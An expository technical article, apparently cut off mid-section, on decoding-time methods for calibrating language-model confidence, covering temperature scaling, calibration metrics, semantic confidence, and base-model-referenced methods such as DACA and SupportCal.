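# Decoding-time methods for calibrating the uncertainty of language models

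## What calibrated uncertainty means and where decoding can change it

A large language model is a neural network that computes a probability for every possible next fragment of a text. A decoder picks one fragment, appends it and runs the network again. A reader deciding how far to trust the resulting answer can look at the probabilities themselves, the variation among answers when the question is repeated, a percentage the model writes beside its answer, or a word such as "probably" in the sentence. Such a signal is calibrated when it matches how often the answers are correct. For example, about 80 per cent of the answers given with 80 per cent confidence should be correct. Glenn Brier published one of the standard measures of calibration in the *Monthly Weather Review* in 1950.

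Language models are often miscalibrated, mostly toward overconfidence. Retraining can improve a model's calibration, but it is expensive, and many people who use a model cannot change its weights. Decoding-time methods don't require changing them. Some methods change the probabilities or the network's internal activations while the model generates text, and others use the same probabilities but compute confidence from them in a different way.

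### From logits to text

The fragments are tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step the network gives every token k in its vocabulary a raw score, the logit zₖ, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

If three candidate tokens have logits of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Greedy decoding always takes the top candidate. Sampling draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, so it picks the top candidate in about two runs out of three. Only differences between logits matter, so adding 5 to all of them doesn't change the probabilities. Adding 1 to a single token's logit (a logit bias) multiplies that token's odds by about 2.7. Dividing all logits by a positive temperature changes how sharp the distribution is but never the order of the candidates, as Mattei and Loureiro (2026) stress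 in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*.

The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the prompt and the tokens before it. This product shrinks as the answer gets longer. For example, ten tokens with a probability of 0.9 each give about 0.35. Many studies therefore take the T-th root of the product for an answer of T tokens, which gives 0.9 in this example.

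### Calibration and ranking

To measure calibration one needs two things for each answer: a confidence between 0 and 1, and a verdict on whether the answer is right. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the answers into bins of similar confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each bin B by its share of the N answers:

ECE = Σ (|B| / N) · |accuracy(B) − confidence(B)|

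The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. Discrimination is separate from calibration and is usually measured by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half.

A signal can do well on one of these and badly on another. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) gives the extreme case of a model that always reports 0.7 and is right 70 per cent of the time. Its calibration is perfect, but its confidence does not help identify the mistakes. The example below comes close to that case, with two confidence scores, A and B, for the same ten invented answers.

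| Answer | Right? | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 0.8 | 0.98 |
| 2 | yes | 0.8 | 0.98 |
| 3 | yes | 0.8 | 0.98 |
| 4 | yes | 0.8 | 0.98 |
| 5 | no | 0.8 | 0.92 |
| 6 | yes | 0.6 | 0.98 |
| 7 | yes | 0.6 | 0.98 |
| 8 | yes | 0.6 | 0.98 |
| 9 | no | 0.6 | 0.92 |
| 10 | no | 0.6 | 0.92 |

Score A is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of 0, because four of the five answers at 0.8 are right and three of the five at 0.6 are. But it ranks answers poorly. Seven right and three wrong answers make 21 pairs, and A scores the right answer higher in 8 of them, ties in 10 and scores the wrong one higher in 3, for an AUROC of 0.62. Score B ranks every right answer above every wrong one (AUROC 1) but is badly overconfident, with an average confidence of 0.96 against an accuracy of 0.70, which gives an ECE of 0.26. The Brier score, which reflects both faults, is 0.20 for A and 0.25 for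 B. A constant confidence of 0.7 would give 0.21, so using two levels of confidence improves A's Brier score by only 0.01.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense's claim that ranking is the less useful property for deployment seems hasty. A system that withholds every answer scoring below 0.95 on B withholds exactly the three wrong ones, and no threshold on score A does this. One can also replace B's two values with better-calibrated ones afterwards, but replacing A's values cannot separate right and wrong answers that share the same value.

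Experiments also show that calibration can improve while discrimination gets worse. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a stage of supervised fine-tuning cut ECE on unfamiliar tasks from 46.94 to 25.49 per cent while AUROC fell from 65.71 to 61.20, a decline that reporting ECE alone would have missed.

### Four signals, one question

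Much confusion in this field comes from using "the model's uncertainty" for quantities with different definitions. For example, a model might be asked "Which city is the capital of Kazakhstan?" and reply with only a name. The correct answer is Astana, which was called Nur-Sultan from 2019 to 2022. Almaty was the capital until 1997. In an invented sample of 50 replies, 27 are Astana, 15 are Nur-Sultan and 8 are Almaty.

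The next-token probability of "Astana" is then about 0.54, if the name is a single token. This is the probability of a string, so it depends on how the model phrases its answer. If the model answered in full sentences, the first token would be "The", and its probability would not measure how likely the model considers any city.

Confidence can also be measured by the spread of meanings across repeated samples. Astana and Nur-Sultan are the same place, so 42 of the 50 replies agree, and confidence rises to 0.84. Entropy, the average surprise of a distribution, drops from 0.99 nats over the three names to 0.44 nats over the two cities. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) keeps the counts as well as the ratio by treating confidence as a Beta distribution with parameters 42 and 8, so a larger sample with the same agreement gives a narrower estimate. All these results depend on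 how replies are grouped, and confidence returns to 0.54 if the grader treats Nur-Sultan as a different answer.

Suppose the user now asks for a percentage, and the model writes "99%". This verbalized confidence consists of tokens like any other output, and nothing in the decoder forces it to match the probabilities behind the answer. The model may also hedge, as in "I believe it is Astana, though my information may be out of date". A hedge has no numerical value until somebody assigns one. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the usual method, in which manual rules or a second model turn a phrase such as "I am not very sure" into a number such as 0.3. A reader might give the Astana sentence 0.6. The same answer then has confidences of 0.54, 0.84, 0.99 and 0.6, which do not contradict one another.

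Even for a fixed answer, token probability depends on the preceding text. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, took answers from five open models on four question-answering datasets, held each answer, its verbalized confidence and its correctness verdict constant, and varied only the text before the answer. The mean token score was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 within the prompt that had originally elicited the answers, which asked for a best guess and a probability. The token score's AUROC rose from 0.568 to 0.757 with this change, moving from below to above that of verbalized confidence, which stayed at 0.702. On ECE, the better of the two signals switched in 8 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset. Most of the shift came from the wording of the instruction, which suggests that a low score after a bare question often reflects an unexpected style of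 reply more than doubt about the fact.

Hedging has a similar weakness. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested whether a model uses markers such as "perhaps" or "it is likely" consistently, even if not in their usual sense. For each marker in each of 13 models and 11 datasets, they averaged the confidence of the sentences containing it. A sentence's confidence was lower the more sampled replies contradicted it. Predicting a sentence's confidence from its marker gave a mean error of 0.08 to 0.16 within a dataset and 0.12 to 0.29 across datasets. Much of the apparent stability in the markers' order came from the contrast between hedged and unhedged sentences. Without the unhedged sentences, the rank correlation for Qwen3-32B fell from 0.88 to 0.27.

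This seems to conflict with *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (Tao, Dong and colleagues, 2025), which compared 80 models on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU-Pro and found hedging the best of three signals, ahead of token probability and stated numbers on both ECE and AUROC. But Liu and Cohan compare individual markers with the model's own variability, while Tao and colleagues compare a second model's impression of the whole reply with the correct answer. That impression can reflect things other than hedging. Tao and colleagues attribute the high AUROC of some small models to replies that ignored the instructions, which the second model rated as uncertain and many of which were wrong.

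### Where overconfidence comes from

Pretraining teaches a network to predict the next token of existing text, producing a base model. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant through supervised examples of good replies and often through reinforcement learning, which rewards replies that people prefer or that a program can verify. Base models are fairly well calibrated on the tokens of multiple-choice answers, but post-training tends to worsen this calibration.

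Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, measured the calibration of six open models on the benchmark MMLU, counting the probabilities of all four options. Average ECE was 0.062 for the base versions, 0.193 for the instruction-tuned versions under the same plain prompt, and 0.220 once the chat format was added. Accuracy also rose. The increase in ECE varied widely between models, from 0.057 to 0.109 in the large Llama 3.1 model and from 0.062 to 0.421 in the small Gemma 3. They also found that instruction-tuned models rate an answer more highly when the conversation presents it as their own than when it presents the identical answer as the user's. The average difference was 0.16 for the probability of "true" and 0.27 for verbal labels such as "very high".

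Those results concern single answer letters. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, asked whether base models are also calibrated on meanings. Their definition starts from a collapsing function B, which assigns every possible reply z to a question x to a class, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" fall together. The model's probability for class k is the sum over all replies in it:

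π(k | x) = Σ p(z | x), over all z with B(x, z) = k

Semantic confidence is the largest of these class probabilities, which is 0.84 in the Kazakhstan example. The model is semantically calibrated if, among questions with a semantic confidence of 0.7, the top class is right 70 per cent of the time.

To estimate it, they gave each model five worked examples and then drew 50 replies per question at temperature 1. They used up to 10,000 questions from each of two mathematics datasets (GSM8K and OpenMathInstruct-2) and two factual datasets (TriviaQA and SimpleQA). The models, which ranged from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, answered in a word or phrase, in a sentence or, for mathematics, with chain-of-thought reasoning (written intermediate steps). In total, they ran more than 650 evaluations and scored them with a smoothed variant of ECE.

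Nearly all base models that answered directly were well calibrated, including those below one billion parameters, and calibration error did not correlate with accuracy. Many instruction-tuned models were miscalibrated, mostly towards overconfidence. Mistral-7B and a version with only supervised fine-tuning were better calibrated than a version also trained with direct preference optimization, which uses pairs of preferred and rejected replies. With chain-of-thought on mathematics, base models became underconfident. On GSM8K, the most common final answer was almost always right but often won by a weak plurality. If 30 of 50 replies agree and the answer is nearly always correct, a confidence of 0.6 is too low.

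The proposed explanation is based on the training loss. If a base model is 70 per cent confident on a set of questions but right on 60 per cent of them, lowering the log-probability of every reply in its top class by 0.44 would bring its confidence down to 60 per cent and reduce the loss. Pretraining minimizes this loss, so training should already have made this change if it were easy to learn. It is easy to learn only if the network can predict, before the first token, how its replies will divide among the classes. This is plausible for a question about a capital city, but for a hard mathematical problem the network cannot predict which answer its reasoning will reach, so the argument gives no reason to expect calibration. The same is true for models trained on rewards or preferences, because their training optimizes a different objective.

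Nakkiran and colleagues prove one step of this argument, that a model is perfectly calibrated if and only if no correction of this form would reduce its loss. They assume that real pretraining removes all the easy corrections. To test the whole account, they trained small adapters on base models of five sizes to output the distribution of final answers directly from the question. Where the adapter succeeded, the underlying model also tended to be well calibrated, but this is a correlation over 15 points from one dataset. In their November 2025 abstract, they attributed the loss of calibration in post-training to "RL instruction-tuning", while in their ICLR 2026 abstract they attributed it to "instruction-tuning procedures" in general. The earlier, narrower phrase fits the Mistral comparison better, since supervised fine-tuning did little harm there.

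Other experiments also suggest that the training objective affects calibration. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on verifiable mathematics raised confidence and worsened overconfidence in models whose ECE already exceeded 0.3. The reward seems to be responsible, because in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) a reward for correctness alone produced the most overconfident models, while rewards built on the Brier score produced well-calibrated ones. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) found that supervised fine-tuning after reinforcement learning restored calibration in a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

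The one contrary finding comes from Tao and colleagues, who compared Qwen3 models and found that post-training and the reasoning mode each lowered ECE and raised AUROC for all three of their signals. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also tested Qwen3 and found the reverse. The most likely reason is that the two studies measured uncertainty differently. Tao and colleagues asked for a short chain of reasoning, an answer and an uncertainty score in a fixed format, computed token probability over the entire response and discarded replies that broke the format. Base models are poorly prepared for this task. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues used answer letters, which are a cleaner test of how post-training changes the probabilities.

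The effect of reasoning on calibration also varies. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) claims that longer reasoning can raise confidence faster than accuracy, but limits the claim to small models and trick questions. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) studies models that take images as well as text. In most settings, reasoning worsened the calibration of token probability, in one case raising ECE from 0.047 to 0.200, but it improved the calibration of agreement among samples in all 16 comparisons. A plausible cause of the worse token calibration is that the reasoning settles the answer before the model writes it, so the token's probability mostly reflects how well the answer follows from the reasoning.

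It is hard to say how far any of this holds for the strongest commercial systems. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports on nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results.

### Where interventions act, and what "training-free" allows

The four signals are distinct, so an intervention may change one without changing the others. Which signals it can change depends on where it acts.

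| Place | Example | Effect on the Kazakhstan reply | Left alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logits | Add a bias to "perhaps" at every step | More hedging, and different text after each hedge | The raw scores the network computes for a given text |
| Activations | Add a fixed vector to one layer's output | Possibly every later probability, the choice of city included | The weights |
| Reading of a score | Count agreement among samples instead of taking one token's probability | The reported confidence becomes 0.84 instead of 0.54 | Every word of the reply |
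| Finished text | Rewrite "I believe" as "almost certainly" | The impression on the reader | All the model's probabilities |

The same formula can appear in two rows. Temperature changes which replies appear when the decoder applies it during sampling, but changes only the score when someone applies it to stored logits to compute one. Interventions on the tokens of a reasoning passage are grouped with interventions on the logits, even when they target the final confidence. In *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning* (2026), suppressing certain word sequences during reasoning gave better-calibrated confidence than leaving the reasoning alone.

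The theory of Nakkiran and colleagues indicates why a crude change to the logits may not have the intended effect. Lowering a whole class of answers by 0.44 is simple to define for complete replies, but doing it token by token requires the probability, at every step, that the reply will end in that class. A fixed bias on a few words does not provide this information.

Authors describe methods at all four places as training-free, but they sometimes mean different things by it. In the strict sense, a training-free method needs no data. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues propose one that reduces overconfidence by presenting the model's answer as the user's when asking the model for its confidence. More often, a method requires fitting a few numbers on labelled examples, such as a temperature chosen using questions with known answers. But the number of parameters can be much larger. Matrix scaling,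 a generalization that Mattei and Loureiro discuss, replaces the single temperature with a K × K matrix and K offsets, where K is the number of possible outputs. That makes 20 parameters for a four-option question and about ten billion for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens.

In the loosest sense, a decoding-time method only has to leave the language model itself unchanged, so it can include a separate probe trained on labelled examples to predict the model's errors from its activations. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) compares such a probe with surface signals in the output, such as token entropy, the margin between the two leading candidates and hedging words. Like any trained classifier, a probe needs to be tested on held-out data, and its accuracy on new tasks should not be assumed.

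A method can also rely on another model's training. Nakkiran and colleagues fitted nothing to compute semantic confidence, but for the factual questions they generated 50 replies per question and used a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to decide which replies meant the same. Tao and colleagues used a Llama 4 model to score hedges. In both cases, the second model's mistakes affect the measured confidence.

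## Temperature and the sharpness of an answer distribution

Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same temperature τ before the softmax, so option k has the probability

pₖ(τ) = exp(zₖ/τ) / (exp(z₁/τ) + … + exp(z_K/τ))

Suppose three options A, B and C have logits of 3, 1 and 0.

| Temperature | A | B | C | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.52 |
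| 2 | 0.63 | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.91 |

Dividing the logits by τ raises the odds between any two options to the power 1/τ, so at temperature 2, odds of 7.4 to 1 for A over B become 2.7 to 1. Odds above 1 stay above 1 at every temperature, so A is still the top answer. If a service returns only probabilities, one can get the same distribution by raising each probability to the power 1/τ and dividing each result by their sum.

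For a single question, Mattei and Loureiro show that raising the temperature always raises the entropy of the answer distribution, unless all the logits are equal. They also show that, among all distributions with a given entropy, the temperature-scaled one is closest to the original as measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the extra log loss from using one distribution to predict outcomes drawn from another.

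Although raising the temperature never sharpens the answer distribution for a single question, it can make the average over several questions less even. Suppose a model gives A 0.9 and B 0.1 on one question, and A 0.4 and B 0.6 on another. Near temperature zero, it picks A on the first and B on the second, so A's average share is about 0.5. At temperature 1, that share is 0.65. Raising the temperature at every step can also lower the entropy of the distribution over long passages.

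### Fitting one temperature to labelled answers

To calibrate a model in this way, one needs a set of questions with known answers that the model was not trained on. The usual choice of τ minimizes the average log loss, where yᵢ is the correct option for question i:

L(τ) = −(1/n) Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, τ)

Confident wrong answers add a lot to this loss. Lowering the confidence everywhere reduces that amount but slightly raises the loss on each right answer, so the best temperature balances the two effects.

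For example, suppose every question has two options whose logits differ by 2, and the model is right 70 per cent of the time. At temperature 1, its confidence is 0.88 and its log loss is 0.73. Raising the temperature to 2.36 lowers its confidence to 0.70, which matches its accuracy and gives the minimum loss of 0.61.

Mattei and Loureiro prove that the loss has a single minimum if the model gets at least one calibration question wrong. If it gets them all right, the loss keeps falling as the temperature approaches zero, and the fit makes the model completely certain. With a small calibration set this can easily happen by luck. A simple safeguard is to forbid temperatures below 1, so the fit cannot raise confidence.

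A harder problem is that the same temperature applies to every question. Suppose half the questions are as above, and on the other half the logits differ by 4 and the model is right 95 per cent of the time. The first half needs a temperature of 2.36 and the second needs 1.36. Fitting one temperature to all the questions gives about 1.67, which produces confidences of 0.77 and 0.92. The model is still overconfident on the first half and is now underconfident on the second. No single temperature can close the average gap between confidence and accuracy, though the fitted one roughly halves it, from 0.11 to 0.05.

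Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* that the same problem arises between datasets, where a temperature fitted on one often transfers poorly to another. They propose fine-tuning the model instead. A less drastic answer is to let the temperature depend on the input. Researchers had tried this with image classifiers and other neural networks by 2020, and Xie and colleagues brought it to language models in 2024. Mattei and Loureiro trace basic temperature scaling to David Cox, who used the parameter in 1958 to test whether binary predictions were calibrated. It became popular for neural networks after a 2017 paper by Guo and colleagues.

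### Rescaling a confidence and sampling a reply

In most chat interfaces, users raise the temperature to get more varied text, not to calibrate the model's uncertainty. The decoder draws each token from the rescaled distribution, and nobody fits the temperature to labelled answers.

Suppose A is the correct answer in the example with logits 3, 1 and 0. Using a temperature of 2 only to calibrate the confidence leaves A as the reported answer and lowers its confidence from 0.84 to 0.63. Sampling at temperature 2 raises the rate of wrong answers from 16 to 37 per cent.

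The softmax also covers different sets of tokens in the two uses. Calibration on a multiple-choice question usually rescales the logits of the four answer letters and ignores the rest of the vocabulary. Sampling rescales every token, including about 100,000 that make no sense at that point in the text. Suppose one sensible token has a logit 15 higher than each of 100,000 senseless ones. At temperature 1, the senseless tokens have a combined probability of 3 per cent, which rises to 82 per cent at 1.5 and 98 per cent at 2. So a temperature that gives well-calibrated confidence over four letters can produce gibberish when used for sampling.

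### Borrowing confidence from the base model

Labelled answers are expensive in fields such as medicine, where only experts can supply them. Base models are usually better calibrated than the assistants built from them, so a base model's probabilities might replace the labels. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) develops this idea into a method called Disagreement-Aware Confidence Alignment (DACA).

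The simplest version puts the same unlabelled questions to both models and picks the temperature that brings the post-trained model's distribution q as close as possible to the base model's distribution p, by minimizing the average KL divergence:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ pₖ log(pₖ / qₖ(τ))

This is the ordinary log-loss fit with a distribution over the options in place of each correct answer. It works badly because the two models often prefer different answers. Suppose the post-trained model gives options A, B and C the logits 3, 1 and 0, while the base model gives them probabilities of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. No temperature can make the post-trained model prefer B to A, so the closest it can get to the base model is an even split across the three options. The divergence falls from 1.07 at temperature 1 to 0.51 at temperature 2 and 0.31 at temperature 10, and continues to fall at higher temperatures. A few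 such questions can make the shared temperature far too high and leave the model underconfident.

On these questions, the base model's 0.7 is also a poor guide to how often the post-trained model is right when it answers A, because it is the base model's confidence in B. Suppose the models disagree on 30 per cent of questions, and on those the post-trained model is right 60 per cent of the time and the base model 30 per cent. Even if the base model is perfectly calibrated and the post-trained model copies its confidence, that confidence will be too low by an average of 0.3 × (0.6 − 0.3) = 0.09 across all questions.

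DACA therefore drops every question on which the top answers differ:

1. Run both models on the unlabelled questions and record their probabilities for the options.
2. Keep the questions on which both models have the same top answer.
3. Find the temperature that minimizes the average KL divergence on those questions.
4. Apply that temperature to all of the post-trained model's answers, including those on which the base model would disagree.

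Luo, Wang and colleagues tested this on the 57 subjects of MMLU, fitting a separate temperature for each subject. The table gives the average ECE in percentage points. CAPE, another method that needs no labels, averages a model's predictions over different orders of the answer options.

| Model | Uncorrected | CAPE | DACA | Temperature fitted with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 16.4 | 11.5 | 8.4 | 8.7 |
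| Gemma-3-12B-Instruct | 23.7 | 13.9 | 8.6 | 9.7 |
| Yi-1.5-34B-Chat | 16.2 | 10.3 | 9.5 | 8.6 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 12.9 | 9.3 | 7.8 | 8.4 |

DACA did slightly better than labels on three of the four models. This doesn't mean that a base model's predictions are generally more useful than correct answers, because the validation set for each subject was small and a full distribution over four options carries more information per question than one correct letter. With plenty of labelled questions, labels might well do better.

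The base model can come from a different family. On MedMCQA, a set of questions from medical entrance exams, DACA lowered GPT-4o's ECE from 21.2 to between 7.0 and 8.0, depending on which of three small open base models supplied the reference. The best-calibrated base model gave the lowest ECE. DACA also worked after different kinds of post-training. On the same dataset, it lowered ECE from 14.9 to 4.6 for a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained with supervised fine-tuning alone, and from 25.1 to 5.4 for a version then trained with direct preference optimization.

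DACA needs a fixed set of options, so for free-form answers Luo, Wang and colleagues asked each model whether its own answer was correct and used the probability of "Yes" as its confidence. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, DACA then cut the ECE of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct from 31.0 to 5.2. The temperature here calibrates the model's yes-or-no judgement about a finished answer, not the probability of the answer's text.

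They also found that, after the correction, accuracy was higher among answers above a given confidence threshold. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a temperature above 1 lowers every confidence, so fewer answers clear the same threshold, and those that do have the sharpest distributions. A fairer comparison would accept the same number of answers before and after the correction, which would test discrimination, or how well confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones. Temperature can change how questions rank by confidence, but the fit is not designed to improve that ranking.

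### Giving disagreements partial weight

DACA can lose much of its data by discarding every question on which the assistant and its base model disagree. *SupportCal* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found that the median disagreement rate was 29 per cent on MedMCQA and 47 per cent on MathQA, a set of mathematical word problems. Returning some of these questions to the fit at full weight lowered average ECE until roughly 40 to 60 per cent of them were included, after which it rose. This suggests that DACA's temperatures are often a little too low, since it never uses the questions that would raise them.

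SupportCal keeps agreements at full weight and gives each disagreement a weight between 0 and 1. This weight depends first on relative support, which is the base model's probability for the post-trained model's answer divided by the base model's probability for its own most likely answer. In the example above, the base model gives A 0.2 and B 0.7, so the relative support for A is 0.29. If the two probabilities were nearly equal, the relative support would be close to 1.

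A near tie can also occur because the base model lacks the knowledge to answer. The method therefore computes the same ratio for a few other base models of similar size and averages the results. If that average is 0.5, the question's weight is 0.29 × 0.5 = 0.14. The method then chooses the temperature that minimizes the weighted average of the KL divergences from the model's own base. The other base models affect only the weights.

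SupportCal chooses these extra models by trying every combination of a given size and selecting the one that, on average, most supports the post-trained model's answers where its own base model disagrees. This procedure uses no labels, so if several base models share a misconception with the post-trained model, their agreement counts as support just as it would for a correct answer.

Luo, Lin and colleagues also work out exactly when the fit gives a finite temperature. For each question, they average the post-trained model's logits, weighted by the base model's probabilities, and subtract the plain average of the same logits. The best temperature is finite only if the weighted mean of these differences over all questions is positive. In the running example, the weighted average is 1.30 and the plain average is 1.33, so this question alone would push the temperature to infinity.

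The best temperature for a question with K options can be finite even when the base model gives the post-trained model's answer a probability below 1/K. The DACA paper states that it is always infinite in this case, which is true with two options but not always with three. Suppose the post-trained logits are 3, 2.9 and 0 and the base probabilities are 0.30, 0.69 and 0.01. The answer's base probability is below one third, but the best temperature is finite because the average logit weighted by the base probabilities is 2.90, above the unweighted average of 1.97. The models' top choices differ, but both give the third option a low probability, and an even split over all three would lose that information. Some disagreements therefore don't harm the fit, which is another reason not to discard them all.

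The table shows ECE in percentage points, averaged over models. It uses the SupportCal setting with fewer extra base models, though the other setting gave almost the same results.

| Dataset | Models | Uncorrected | CAPE | DACA | SupportCal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 12 | 31.9 | 18.0 | 6.7 | 5.1 |
| MathQA | 7 | 26.4 | 7.5 | 7.8 | 5.7 |
| TweetEval Sentiment | 6 | not given | not given | 16.6 | 15.1 |

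Most of the improvement comes from using a base model at all. The weights add one or two points, and that gain varies by model. More than half of the average improvement over DACA on MathQA comes from Yi-1.5-9B, whose ECE fell from 19.8 to 11.3. For Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B, the difference was below 0.1 points. The second ingredient seems necessary, because relative support alone sometimes did worse than DACA. On MathQA, it gave Qwen2.5-14B an ECE of 8.4, compared with 6.1 for both DACA and the full method.

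SupportCal still left an average error of 15 points on TweetEval, where models label tweets as positive, neutral or negative. On the two question-answering tasks, CAPE beat SupportCal in 4 of the 19 combinations of model and dataset, sometimes by a wide margin. Its error was 4.6 against 10.3 for Yi-1.5-34B on MedMCQA, and 2.1 against 7.4 for Qwen2.5-32B on MathQA. In those 4 cases, averaging over the order of the options seems to have removed errors that a single temperature could not. Luo, Lin and colleagues did not compare SupportCal with a temperature fitted on labels, so it is unknown how much labels would reduce the error on these datasets.

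Both methods also inherit the base model's faults. Nakkiran and colleagues found base models underconfident when they reasoned step by step on mathematics, so matching their confidence in that setting would probably replace overconfidence with underconfidence. The MathQA experiments avoid this problem by using the probabilities of answer options.

### Matching a requested distribution

"Calibration" can also mean that a model's outputs follow a distribution the user has asked for, such as a Poisson distribution with a mean of 4. For this purpose, temperature has to change the replies themselves, and it works much worse than it does for matching a model's confidence to its accuracy.

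Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, compared changing the temperature with fine-tuning on 12 models of 0.6 to 27 billion parameters. They trained small adapters on 24 families of mathematical distributions. One variant used the exact probabilities of each next token as training targets (soft targets), and the other used random draws from the distribution (hard targets). They tested the models on 36 prompts from 12 other families, with 1,000 replies per prompt.

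The replies were scored on valid rate, which is the share that contain a usable number, and on Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance the sampled numbers would have to move to match the target distribution. The distance was divided by the gap between the target's 5th and 95th percentiles, so a score of 0.1 means an average move of a tenth of that gap.

They then sampled from the original models at seven temperatures from 0.5 to 5. Higher temperatures brought some of the larger models slightly closer to the targets. For Qwen3-14B, the distance fell from 0.246 at temperature 1 to 0.209 at temperature 3, still well above the 0.097 and 0.116 of its two fine-tuned versions. But for most models the valid rate fell sharply above 1.5. For GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, it went from 99 per cent at temperature 1 to 78 per cent at 1.5 and 18 per cent at 2. At temperature 3, no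 more than 30 per cent of any model's replies were valid, and at 5 almost none were. The senseless tokens in the earlier example show how this can happen.

As a last test, Baldelli and colleagues chose the best of the seven temperatures for each prompt after seeing the results, which nobody could do in practice. Even so, the distances were larger than those of both fine-tuned versions on ten of the twelve models. The table shows the two exceptions, followed by three of the ten.

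| Model | Original at temperature 1 | Best temperature per prompt | Fine-tuned, soft targets | Fine-tuned, hard targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.313 | 0.182 | 0.237 | 0.209 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.590 | 0.280 | 0.242 | 0.287 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.246 | 0.133 | 0.097 | 0.116 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.241 | 0.172 | 0.104 | 0.120 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.635 | 0.190 | 0.149 | 0.112 |

The temperature was chosen in hindsight and without regard to the valid rate, both of which favour temperature in the comparison. The choice most often fell on temperature 3, where most replies were useless. The one clear win for temperature, on Qwen3-0.6B, is based on few samples, because at most 9.5 per cent of that model's replies were valid at any setting. Small differences mean little, because the hindsight column is a median over prompts, while the other columns average within each family before taking a median.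 For Qwen3-14B, the uncertainty intervals overlap. The overall pattern is still convincing, since fine-tuning achieved its lower distances with nearly all replies valid on the larger models.

Temperature cannot change the order of the options. Suppose a user asks for A 20 per cent of the time, B 50 per cent and C 30 per cent, and the model's logits are 3, 1 and 0. At every temperature, A is more likely than B, and B is more likely than C. The best temperature can do, as measured by KL divergence, is to approach one third for each option, which removes the unwanted preference for A but does not make B the most likely.

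The same limit applies to ordinary questions. If B is the correct answer and the model ranks it second, no temperature can raise its probability above one half, and with these logits it never reaches one third. Temperature can usefully make the wrong answer look less certain, but it cannot make the model rank B first. More flexible formulas can reorder the options, but they may also turn right answers into wrong ones. Mattei and Loureiro prove that, among all corrections that are linear in the logits, temperature scaling is the only one that never changes the top answer, so it can neither reduce accuracy nor correct a mistake.

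Fine-tuning can change the order of the answers, but it alters the weights and can damage other abilities. On 100 school mathematics problems from GSM8K, GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy fell from 62 per cent to 2 or 3 per cent after fine-tuning, while Qwen3-14B's rose slightly from 86 per cent. Baldelli and colleagues suggest that training on short answers without reasoning may have caused the drop. When the user can write down the target distribution, an ordinary random number generator takes less computation and is exact. Fine-tuning is more useful for requests such as "name a random city", where nobody has listed the possible answers or their probabilities.

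## Reading confidence from label and number tokens

A temperature rescales the scores of a fixed set of options, so someone must first choose which tokens to include. Suppose a model has to label a comment as joy or sadness. Its next-token probabilities are 0.30 for "joy", 0.25 for "grief", 0.05 for "sadness" and 0.05 for "happy", with the other 0.35 spread over unrelated words. The model's confidence in joy is 0.30 if we use the raw probability of "joy", but 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.05) = 0.86 if we count only the two labels.

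*What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) computes the probability of an answer letter both with and without dividing by the total for all the letters. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (2026) takes the 20 likeliest next tokens, keeps the answer letters and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. Discarding the other tokens is reasonable when the labels are letters, because most of those tokens are spaces, punctuation and the opening words of sentences. When the labels are ordinary words, the discarded tokens may be evidence for one of them. If the labels are "joy" and "sadness", for example, discarding "grief" removes evidence for sadness and can make joy look almost certain.

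### Counting the synonyms

Researchers first treated this as a problem of accuracy. In *Surface Form Competition*, Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) pointed out that strings with the same meaning, such as "computer" and "PC", compete for probability, so a wrong option can outrank the right one. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) showed that synonyms cannot change which option ranks first if the total probability of all strings outside the options is smaller than the gap between the top two options.

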